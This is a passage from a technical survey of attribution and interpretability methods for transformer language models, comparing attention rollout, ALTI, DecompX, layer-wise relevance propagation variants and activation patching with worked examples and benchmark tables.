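*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that the hidden state carried forward by the residual connection already contains context from the layers below. Words can therefore have more than a slight influence on one another even when the share in each layer is low.

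Two methods from 2022 use such vectors instead of attention weights in the rollout. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) includes the residual connection and normalisation that follow the feed-forward block, but leaves out the block itself. On a sentiment task, the rank correlation of the scores with input times gradient rose from −0.11 for plain attention weights to 0.44 for vector lengths and 0.73 with the first residual connection. The first normalisation alone lowered it to −0.21, and the complete method reached 0.77. These figures measure agreement with another explanation method, which is weak evidence of faithfulness.

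*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI, which scores each token by how close its transformed vector is to the attention block's output, rather than by the vector's length. Suppose two tokens have the transformed vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 0), which sum to (1, 1). By length, the second token contributes about 31 percent of the total. ALTI instead adds up the absolute differences between each vector's entries and the output's, which gives distances of 1 and 3. It subtracts each distance from the size of the output, here 1 + 1 = 2, and sets negative results to zero. The scores are then 1 and 0, so the first token gets the whole contribution. The zero reflects that the second vector points away from the output, but it also hides that the output would have been different without that vector.

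Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with other methods by removing the words each method ranked highest. On BERT's sentiment predictions for short sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for integrated gradients, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout. GlobEnc did worse than integrated gradients even though it agrees closely with a gradient method. Neither ALTI nor GlobEnc includes the classifier on top of the final hidden state, so their scores cannot show whether a word supports or opposes a class.

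### Carrying the vectors through the whole model

Rollout reduces each vector to a single number at every layer, which discards its direction. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the vectors. It writes each hidden state as a sum of vectors, one per input word, and passes them through each subsequent layer up to the classifier. Each word gets a signed score for every class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit.

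The feed-forward block is difficult to decompose because applying a nonlinear function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each term and adding the results. DecompX divides a neuron's output by its input and multiplies each word's share of the input by this ratio. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If one word supplies 3 and another −1, the input and output are both 2, the ratio is 1, and the words get scores of 3 and −1. If the words supply 2 and −3, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so both words get 0, even though the neuron would have output 2 without the second word. The scores always sum to the neuron's output, but they miss the effect of a word that switches a neuron off.

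Modarressi and colleagues masked the top-ranked words in BERT's input and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class:

| Method | Sentiment | Inference | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Input times gradient | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
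| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX did best on every task, while ALTI no longer beat integrated gradients on two of the four. The comparison somewhat favours DecompX, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient scores to lengths, which have no sign. Words that oppose the predicted class can then rank near the top, and masking them raises that class's probability. Leaving the classifier out of DecompX lowered its score more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks, which also suggests that much of its advantage comes from having signed scores for the right class.

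### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* recomputes the layer instead of approximating the feed-forward block. Its method, value zeroing, measures how much token i depends on token j in a given layer. It sets j's value vectors to zero in all heads, computes i's new hidden state, and measures its cosine distance from the original. Queries, keys and attention weights don't change, so in a single head this measures the contribution a × v from the earlier three-token example, not the leave-one-out effect.

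The paper tested the method on sentences in which one "cue" word determines the correct form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [...] not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". Value zeroing gave the cue words more weight than the other measures of mixing did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extends value zeroing to speech models.

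An explanation that highlights the cue word is plausible but may not reflect what the model used, so the paper also replaced each input word and measured the change in the probability of the correct form. Value zeroing's rank correlation with these changes was 0.26 in the original BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task. No other method did better, but these correlations are low. This may be partly because value zeroing describes one layer at a time and needs rollout to combine the layers. It also uses cosine distance, which has no sign and so can't show whether a word made the correct form more or less likely.

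### Results on a current language model

Most of these tests used BERT-sized classifiers, but Jantsch and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores below are recovery minus disruption, in percentage points, so a high score means the top-ranked tokens were both necessary and sufficient for the answer. DePass is a recent method that, like DecompX, carries separate vectors forward through the model.

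| Method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Rollout did worse than average attention on all three datasets and worse than chance on the first. The build-up of shares at the first token probably explains some of this. Average attention also beat DePass on all three, so including the vectors does not guarantee a better ranking. The test favored average attention by leaving out special tokens on the factual prompts and ranking only the words of the passage or review in the other two tasks, so the large weights on the start token could not hurt its results.

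Jantsch and colleagues' own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, did best. It propagates the answer's unembedding vector backwards through a linear approximation of the network and multiplies the result by each token's embedding. Unlike DecompX, it also traces influence through the queries and keys, so it can credit a word for directing attention to other words.

### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

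Hidden states can also show when a prediction takes shape. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. If hₗ is the last token's hidden state after layer l and u is the unembedding vector for "Paris", then

logit lens after layer l = norm(hₗ) · u

where "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. Direct logit attribution, by contrast, applies to single components. With the model's rescaling included, the formula for a component's output c is

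direct contribution of c = (c · u) / s

where s is the scaling factor that the model applied to the final hidden state.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) explains that the logit lens reads the running total and direct logit attribution reads the individual terms of the same sum. It also shows that, for a choice between two answers, replacing u with the difference between their unembedding vectors gives the log-odds of one answer against the other, since the softmax denominators cancel.

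Suppose a two-layer model adds these amounts to the logit of "Paris", with the scaling factor fixed at 1:

| Component | Direct contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Feed-forward, layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

The logit lens gives 0.8 after the first layer and 2.5 after the second, but the information behind this rise may come from the first layer. The attention block in layer 2 might only copy something that the attention block in layer 1 wrote in a direction unrelated to u. Without the first attention block, the second would then add nothing, and the logit would fall from 2.5 to 0.4. The first block's total effect would be 2.1, although its direct contribution is 0.1. Both methods miss this because they skip the later layers. A low logit halfway through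 the model therefore does not mean that the information is missing from the hidden state.

Rescaling causes a smaller error. If the final hidden state is (3, 4), u = (1, 0), and the model divides the state by its length over √2, the logit is 3√2/5 = 0.85. A component that wrote (0, 4) has a direct contribution of zero, but removing it leaves (3, 0). The model divides this by a smaller number, so the logit rises to 1.41. Chlenski and colleagues derive a general formula for this indirect effect, and found the effect to be small when they removed sentences from yes-or-no reading questions.

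ALTI-Logit extends direct logit attribution to words. It splits the contribution of each attention block among the tokens the block attended to and uses ALTI to trace these shares back to the input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* and extend it from older models such as GPT-2 to the Llama family. The word scores and the contributions of the feed-forward blocks add up to the logit, but the method does not divide the feed-forward contributions among words. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so a word's score leaves out its effect on where the model attends.

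### What probing can establish

The logit lens finds only information that already points towards an output token. To look for other information, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new texts, the hidden state contains information about it.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* trained probes to read singular or plural from the hidden state of BERT's masked word. The probes' accuracy rose with depth, jumping at layers 4 and 9 in the version of BERT trained on the task. Value zeroing assigned more importance to the cue word in the layers where probes did well, with a rank correlation across layers of about 0.65. The correlation for input times gradient was −0.96 or lower, and the paper concluded that gradients are unreliable for analysing single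 layers. But the negative correlation could also arise because gradients at a given layer measure how much the rest of the model still depends on the cue word's position. Once the information has moved to the masked word, that dependence should fall while the probe's accuracy rises.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. Suppose a final hidden state is (2, −1), where the first entry encodes number and the second encodes tense, and the unembedding vector of "do" minus that of "does" is (1, 0). A probe can read the tense perfectly from the second entry, but setting that entry to zero leaves the log-odds of "do" over "does" at 2, if we ignore rescaling. The effect of a change in the hidden state depends on its direction as well as its size, and this change is at right angles to the only direction that affects the choice. In an earlier layer, the entry could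 still affect the choice if a later layer uses it.

Showing that a model uses the information in its hidden states requires an intervention. In one of the paper's examples, the trained BERT had to choose between "were" and "is", and the cue was again "pictures". Replacing "pictures" with an unknown token lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. The model therefore relied on the word, and the probes had shown that its hidden states encode number. But the replacement removed everything about the word, including its meaning, so it does not isolate the role of number. Amnesic probing, a method by Elazar and colleagues that Arras and colleagues describe, removes only one property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and measures how the model's predictions change.

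## The case for combining attention with gradients

Multiplying an attention weight by the length of a vector shows how much a head took from a token, but not whether that information raised or lowered the output, or what later layers did with it. Attention weights are also the same whichever output is being explained, as Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) note in *AttnLRP*. The gradient of a logit with respect to an attention weight provides this missing information. It has a sign, differs between logits, and is calculated with the chain rule through every layer between the weight and the output.

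Some researchers therefore combine attention weights with gradients, most simply by multiplying them. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a more elaborate method, uses attention weights to determine how a backward pass divides the credit for an output.

### Attention times gradient

In a single head whose output goes straight to the logit, the gradient with respect to a token's attention weight is v, the effect of its value vector at full weight. Attention times gradient is then a × v. For the three-token head from the earlier examples, this gives:

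| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient for the weight | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Positive part only | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

The product correctly ranks the second token highest and gives the third a negative score. The first token's score has the wrong sign because the product doesn't account for how the other weights grow when a token is removed.

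A deep model has one such product for every layer, head and pair of positions, so a method also needs a way to combine them. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, average over everything, after setting negative gradients to zero:

score of token j = average of aᵢⱼ · max(0, gᵢⱼ)

Here gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the logit with respect to aᵢⱼ, and the average runs over all layers, heads and attending positions i. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes Grad-SAM alongside AttCAT, which also includes the hidden states and their gradients.

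Grad-SAM ignores the mixing of words in upper layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine the products across layers much as attention rollout does. In each layer they average the positive parts over the heads, which gives a matrix Ā, and update a running matrix of scores R, which starts as the identity matrix:

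R ← R + ĀR

Unlike rollout, this method gives different scores for different classes, and a layer's influence depends on its gradients instead of being fixed. It also applies to models that process text and images together.

Both methods discard negative evidence, so the third token in the example gets the same score as a token with no influence. Barkan and colleagues justify this with their finding that many attention weights across BERT-base's 144 heads are close to zero and have negative gradients. These produce small negative terms that, added together, can outweigh the few large positive ones.

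They tested the choice by keeping only the top-ranked words of each text (20 percent for AG News, 30 percent for IMDB), masking the rest, and measuring BERT's F1 score:

| Ranking | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Average attention | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient for the attention weights | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Positive part of that gradient | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 |
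| Grad-SAM | 0.921 | 0.949 |

Discarding the negative gradients accounts for most of the improvement. After that step, multiplying by attention adds only 0.010 on AG News and 0.003 on IMDB, so these results only weakly support the idea that each signal is inadequate without the other. Barkan and colleagues instead masked the top 20 percent of words, and masking those ranked highest by Grad-SAM caused the largest drop in accuracy on three of four datasets. On AG News, masking the words ranked highest by attention from the classification token caused a larger drop (0.177 against 0.140).

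Discarding the negative terms helps a surprising amount, possibly because many of them don't correspond to effects of removal. If a word's positive and negative contributions really cancelled, the sum would correctly give a net effect of zero. But suppose every value vector in a head lowers the logit by 1. Attention times gradient then gives every token a negative score, even though removing any one of them leaves the head's contribution to the logit at −1. The removal formula avoids this by comparing each value with the head's output, as v − o, while the gradient for an attention weight contains only v.

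### Testing the sign of the top score

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether explanations get the direction of an effect right. For each input, they removed the token or image region with the largest absolute score and recorded whether the probability of the predicted class moved in the direction the score implied. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token.

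The test used VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images. The table shows the share of inputs with the wrong sign and the comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed.

| Method | Wrong sign | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Attention times vector length | 0.423 | 0.146 |
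| Attention rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Input times gradient | 0.501 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer | 0.287 | 0.127 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.212 | 0.318 |

Raw attention had the wrong sign almost as often as random scores. In simpler recurrent and convolutional models with one attention layer, it had the wrong sign in 31 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for attention times gradient.

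The lack of negative values can't fully explain why raw attention fails, though Liu and colleagues consider it the main cause. Input times gradient can give negative scores and was wrong half the time, while Chefer and colleagues' method never does and was wrong least often. A method without negative scores can pass the test by setting negative products to zero, which keeps opposing tokens from ranking first.

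An ablation supports this reading. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had the wrong sign in 31 percent of cases. Multiplying it by only the gradient's sign reduced this to 16 percent, by only its size to 15 percent, and by both to 2 percent. On AG News, size alone helped more than sign alone (7 percent wrong signs versus 18 percent). So gradients improve attention both by showing the direction of a token's effect and by filtering out tokens that later layers barely use.

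The test considers only the highest-scoring token, and when removing that token hardly changes the output, the sign of the change is nearly random. The results for transformers come from two models from 2022 or earlier, tested on questions about images. They show that raw attention from the last layer was a poor guide to the direction of a token's effect in those models, but they don't provide an error rate for current language models.

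### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Attention times gradient covers the attention blocks but accounts for the values, feed-forward blocks and residual connections only through the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides up the output at every step of the network. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to explain image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early adaptation of LRP to transformers, but it applied LRP only as far back as the attention heads because its aim was to measure the importance of heads, not input words.

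LRP calls its attribution scores "relevance". It starts by giving the chosen logit a relevance equal to its own value and then works backwards, layer by layer. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same:

logit = sum of relevance in the last layer = … = sum of relevance over the input

To pass relevance through a linear layer, one divides it in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron j has the value zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ and the relevance Rⱼ, input i receives

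Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron, so its value is 4. If the neuron has a relevance of 2, the inputs get relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 6 and −5.9 give the neuron a value of 0.1, so a relevance of 1 would split into 60 and −59. In practice, researchers add a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares are 30 and −29.5, and half of the relevance is lost. Bias terms also absorb some relevance, so the scores usually add up to the logit only approximately.

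A nonlinear function with one input and one output passes all of its output's relevance to its input. For feed-forward blocks, this gives the same proportional split as DecompX, which works forwards, so neither method gives a word credit for switching a neuron off.

In a purely linear network without biases, LRP and input times gradient both give exactly the leave-one-out effects. In transformers the two methods differ, and *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced the difference to two places where input times gradient breaks the conservation rule.

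The first is the normalization step that rescales hidden states. Doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the input is close to zero. Input times gradient therefore assigns the inputs a total relevance of nearly zero, however large the relevance of the output. The second is the attention head. In the three-token example, the input-times-gradient scores add up to 0.37, but the head's output is 0.16. The extra 0.21 is the covariance between the attention scores and the values. In a real head, input times gradient counts this covariance twice, once through the keys and once through the queries.

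### Two treatments of attention

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the scaling factors and the attention weights as constants. An attention head then becomes a linear layer, and the usual rule divides the head's relevance among the tokens in proportion to attention weight times value. Later papers call this method CP-LRP. It requires no special software, because one can mark the scaling factors and attention weights as constants in the code and compute input times gradient as usual.

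In a single head, CP-LRP gives a × v, the same as attention times gradient before the negative scores are removed. It assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. If a prompt describes two cities and asks about one of them, the words of the question may determine which city a head attends to, but in that head CP-LRP credits only the positions the head took information from.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also credits the queries and keys. When the network multiplies two quantities, each gets half of the relevance, so half goes to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. Edin and colleagues later used the same halving in GIM. The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax, for which Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule

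R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ))

where sᵢ is the attention score before the softmax and aᵢ the resulting weight. Finally, each score's relevance is split equally between query and key. The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax over N zeros still outputs 1/N for each token, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs and acts like a bias. They report that most earlier rules, which forced conservation at this step, could become numerically unstable.

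The second token of the three-token head contributes 0.30, so its value and weight get 0.15 each. The relevance of all three weights adds up to half the output, 0.08. The token's score is 1.10, so the softmax rule gives 1.10 × (0.15 − 0.3 × 0.08) = 0.14, and half of this, 0.07, goes to the token's key. The token's total relevance is 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
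| CP-LRP | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| AttnLRP with scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| AttnLRP with scores of −1.21, −1.90 and −3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Leave-one-out effect | −0.09 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

The table omits the query's share, which is 0.05 in both AttnLRP rows and goes to the token that does the attending.

In the first AttnLRP row, passing credit through the softmax helps a little. It lowers the first token's score, which is too high under CP-LRP because that method ignores the competition for attention. The second AttnLRP row shows the result of subtracting 3 from every attention score. The subtraction doesn't change the attention weights, the output or any leave-one-out effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But the softmax rule multiplies by sᵢ itself, so the third token, which lowers the output most, now ranks first. Input times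 gradient has the same problem because it contains the same factor. In a trained model, a component shared by all the keys could produce such a shift, but the example can't show how often this changes a ranking in practice.

### Where the two variants disagree

Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that LRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that AttnLRP's rule for products has this problem too. For example, the function x₁x₂x₃ outputs 24 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. If a network computes this as (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives 12 to the product 2 × 3 and 12 to the 4, then splits the first 12 equally, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Each input's leave-one-out effect is 24 in both networks,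 because setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

To see whether this matters outside arithmetic, they trained small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Two networks with the same weights and outputs multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79, and neither set correlated noticeably with the leave-one-out effects (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects, so consistency across implementations doesn't make a method accurate.

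In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products fixes the order of computation, so this exact ambiguity can't arise. Dependence on that order is also a more serious fault in a method that aims to estimate what would happen if a word were removed than in one that aims to describe a model's internal steps.

The experiments on BERT are more directly relevant to explaining text. The table compares each method's scores with the effects of masking single tokens in SST's sentences and in IMDB's longer reviews. The last two columns show BERT's average output on SST as tokens are removed in order of rank. If a ranking is good, this average is low when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first and high when the lowest-ranked are removed first.

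| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Highest-ranked removed first, SST | Lowest-ranked removed first, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.11 |

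On SST, CP-LRP correlated much better with the leave-one-out effects than AttnLRP did, but removing AttnLRP's top tokens reduced the output more. Both variants beat the leave-one-out ranking on that second measure. This is possible because removing two words together can change the output even when removing either one alone barely does. On IMDB, the two variants had nearly the same correlation with the leave-one-out effects, and CP-LRP did slightly better on both deletion measures.

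You and colleagues attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST to its softmax rule. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current scores, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token. To test this explanation, they held attention weights constant in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On SST, holding them constant in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. They conclude that the rule causes most of its errors in middle and late layers.

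The detailed results for IMDB fit this conclusion less well. Holding the attention weights constant in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from holding them constant in roughly the first seven to nine layers. The evidence for a large advantage of CP-LRP therefore comes from one dataset of short sentences and one model.

### Results on more recent models

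Arras and colleagues compared the two variants on about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. They explained the difference between the logits of the two forms and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the share of sentences in which it was.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient length | Random |
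|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit beat both. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order differs between model families. Gradient length, which matched AttnLRP on BERT-base, was barely better than chance on Llama.

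The test assumes that if a model chose the right verb form, it relied on the subject. This is reasonable for grammar, but the test doesn't remove the subject to confirm it. AttnLRP may also have an advantage on this test, because it credits a word for attracting attention as well as for the information it supplies, and an attention head that finds a verb's subject must select it from among other nouns.

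In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less difference in a comparison on real language model errors. They studied failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and tool use. For each failure, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, and explained the difference between their logits. On 60 of these failures, they then masked the highest-ranked input tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

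| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The gradient gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both LRP variants put more weight on the instruction not to use commas, including the words "not allowed" and "commas", and AttnLRP concentrated on it slightly more.

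The same case shows why the sign is useful. A word that counts against the comma should have a negative score. In AttnLRP's heat-maps, "commas" had a negative score for the 4-billion-parameter model but not for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which made the mistake. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the smaller model giving the instruction too little weight. Raw attention could have shown at most whether the model attended to the word.

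A difference of 0.3 tokens over 60 cases is too small to show that AttnLRP is better than CP-LRP. The gap to the gradient is larger, but part of it may come from the choice of baseline. If Tan and colleagues used the gradient's length, as is common, the baseline couldn't separate words that supported the error from words that opposed it. The test also counts any change of prediction as a success, even if the new token is also wrong.

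The wider study kept only failures that could be corrected by replacing a single token, which made up 17 to 41 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark. On three of the benchmarks, human annotators thought that AttnLRP's scores for the input words showed what had gone wrong in most of these cases. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, even when the annotators could also trace relevance through the hidden states. Knowing which words a model relied on may not help much when the mistake is in a calculation.

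### Credit for position

The keys and queries in most current models also encode a token's position in the text. In models such as Llama, each layer rotates them by an angle that depends on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier variants of LRP lose the part of the explanation that comes from position. Their method, positional LRP, builds on AttnLRP and assigns half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. It then adds the positive parts of these positional scores over all layers to the usual score of the token at that position.

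On text, positional LRP improved modestly on AttnLRP. On one measure, where higher is better, it scored 0.796 against AttnLRP's 0.779 for Llama 2 7B on film reviews. For Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.377 against 0.365 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.562 against 0.559 on predicting the next token. For image models, positional LRP was better at identifying unimportant regions but had mixed results for the most important ones.

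Positional scores alone came close to AttnLRP on the film reviews (0.771) and slightly beat it on the multiple-choice questions (0.374). Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries an important part of the signal. But a token's positional score also reflects which tokens the heads selected for their content, because it is computed from the relevance of the token's queries and keys. The result is therefore better evidence for a broader claim, that relevance passing through the attention weights contains useful information about the input.

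How that relevance is summed seems to matter as much as including it. When Bakish and colleagues left out the separate positive sums for each layer, the score on film reviews fell to 0.759, below that of ordinary AttnLRP. As with Grad-SAM, much of the benefit came from stopping negative terms from cancelling positive ones.

Passing credit through attention weights therefore has a good rationale but has shown no consistent advantage so far. Words affect a prediction partly by changing where heads attend, which CP-LRP ignores by design. AttnLRP's softmax rule captures some of this effect, but it relies on a local slope and on the absolute level of the attention scores, neither of which determines the effect of removing a word. Layer-wise Target Propagation also traces influence through queries and keys, but with a different rule. CP-LRP and AttnLRP each need only one forward and one backward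 pass, so a user can run both and test the words on which they disagree by removing them.

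## The case for intervening on activations

Most methods described so far calculate scores from a model's run on one text, and researchers then check the scores by changing the text. Others think researchers should start by making a change, and that a signal explains a prediction only if changing the signal changes the output. Kadem and Zheng defend this view for attention heads.

### Activation patching

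The simplest test sets a head's output to zero, which removes everything the head contributes. Activation patching, a more specific test, overwrites some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

The experiment takes two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with the indirect object, "Mary". With made-up numbers, the steps are:

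1. Run the model on this sentence and subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". Suppose the difference is 3.
2. Run the model on a counterfactual sentence in which Mary gives the apple: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John", and the difference is −3. Save the activations.
3. Run the model on the original sentence again, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at the last token, with its saved value. All later layers respond to the replacement.

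If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the patch has moved the output a third of the way from one answer to the other, so the head's output carries information about who receives the apple. If the difference stays at 3, that information probably reaches the output by another route. Patching in the opposite direction, from the original run into the counterfactual one, tests whether a single activation is enough to bring back "Mary". Researchers usually repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

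The counterfactual sentence determines what the experiment measures. Both sentences contain the same two names, so a head that only detects that names are present has nearly the same activation in both, and patching it has almost no effect. If the second sentence contained a random third name instead, the experiment would show why the model prefers the right name to a random one.

Patching a token's embedding has the same effect as replacing the word in the text, so tests that replace words are a special case of activation patching.

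### Attribution patching as input times gradient

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. Let a be an activation in the run we want to patch, a′ its value in the other run, and M the output, here the logit difference. Then

true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

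Two forward passes provide a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass provides all the gradients.

With a′ = 0, the estimate is −∇M(a) · a. This is input times gradient with the sign reversed, since that method estimates how much the output would drop if the activation were zero. Attribution patching uses the same formula with the counterfactual activation as the baseline instead of zero. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) remark in *Matryoshka Attribution* that interpretability researchers rediscovered input times gradient and renamed it.

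The estimate therefore has the weaknesses of input times gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimate explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true effects and made them look about twice as large as they were. *AtP* (2024) found that it can miss important components when the softmax is so saturated that its gradient is nearly zero, or when positive and negative effects cancel. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.09) between estimated and true effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots using images and written instructions.

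Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed where the error comes from. With δ = a′ − a and H as the matrix of second derivatives of M,

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

If M were a², changing a from 1 to 3 would raise M by 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 2 × 2 = 4. The second-order term, ½ × 2 × 2², adds the remaining 4.

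Zhang and Wang found that the error comes from curvature in the response of the rest of the network, and that this curvature was almost uncorrelated with that of the nonlinearity at the patched neuron. Their correction computes the second-order term with one extra backward pass. For large changes, they divide the path from a to a′ into several steps and correct each one.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model has to supply facts, and the counterfactual prompt has a random token in place of one word.

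| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

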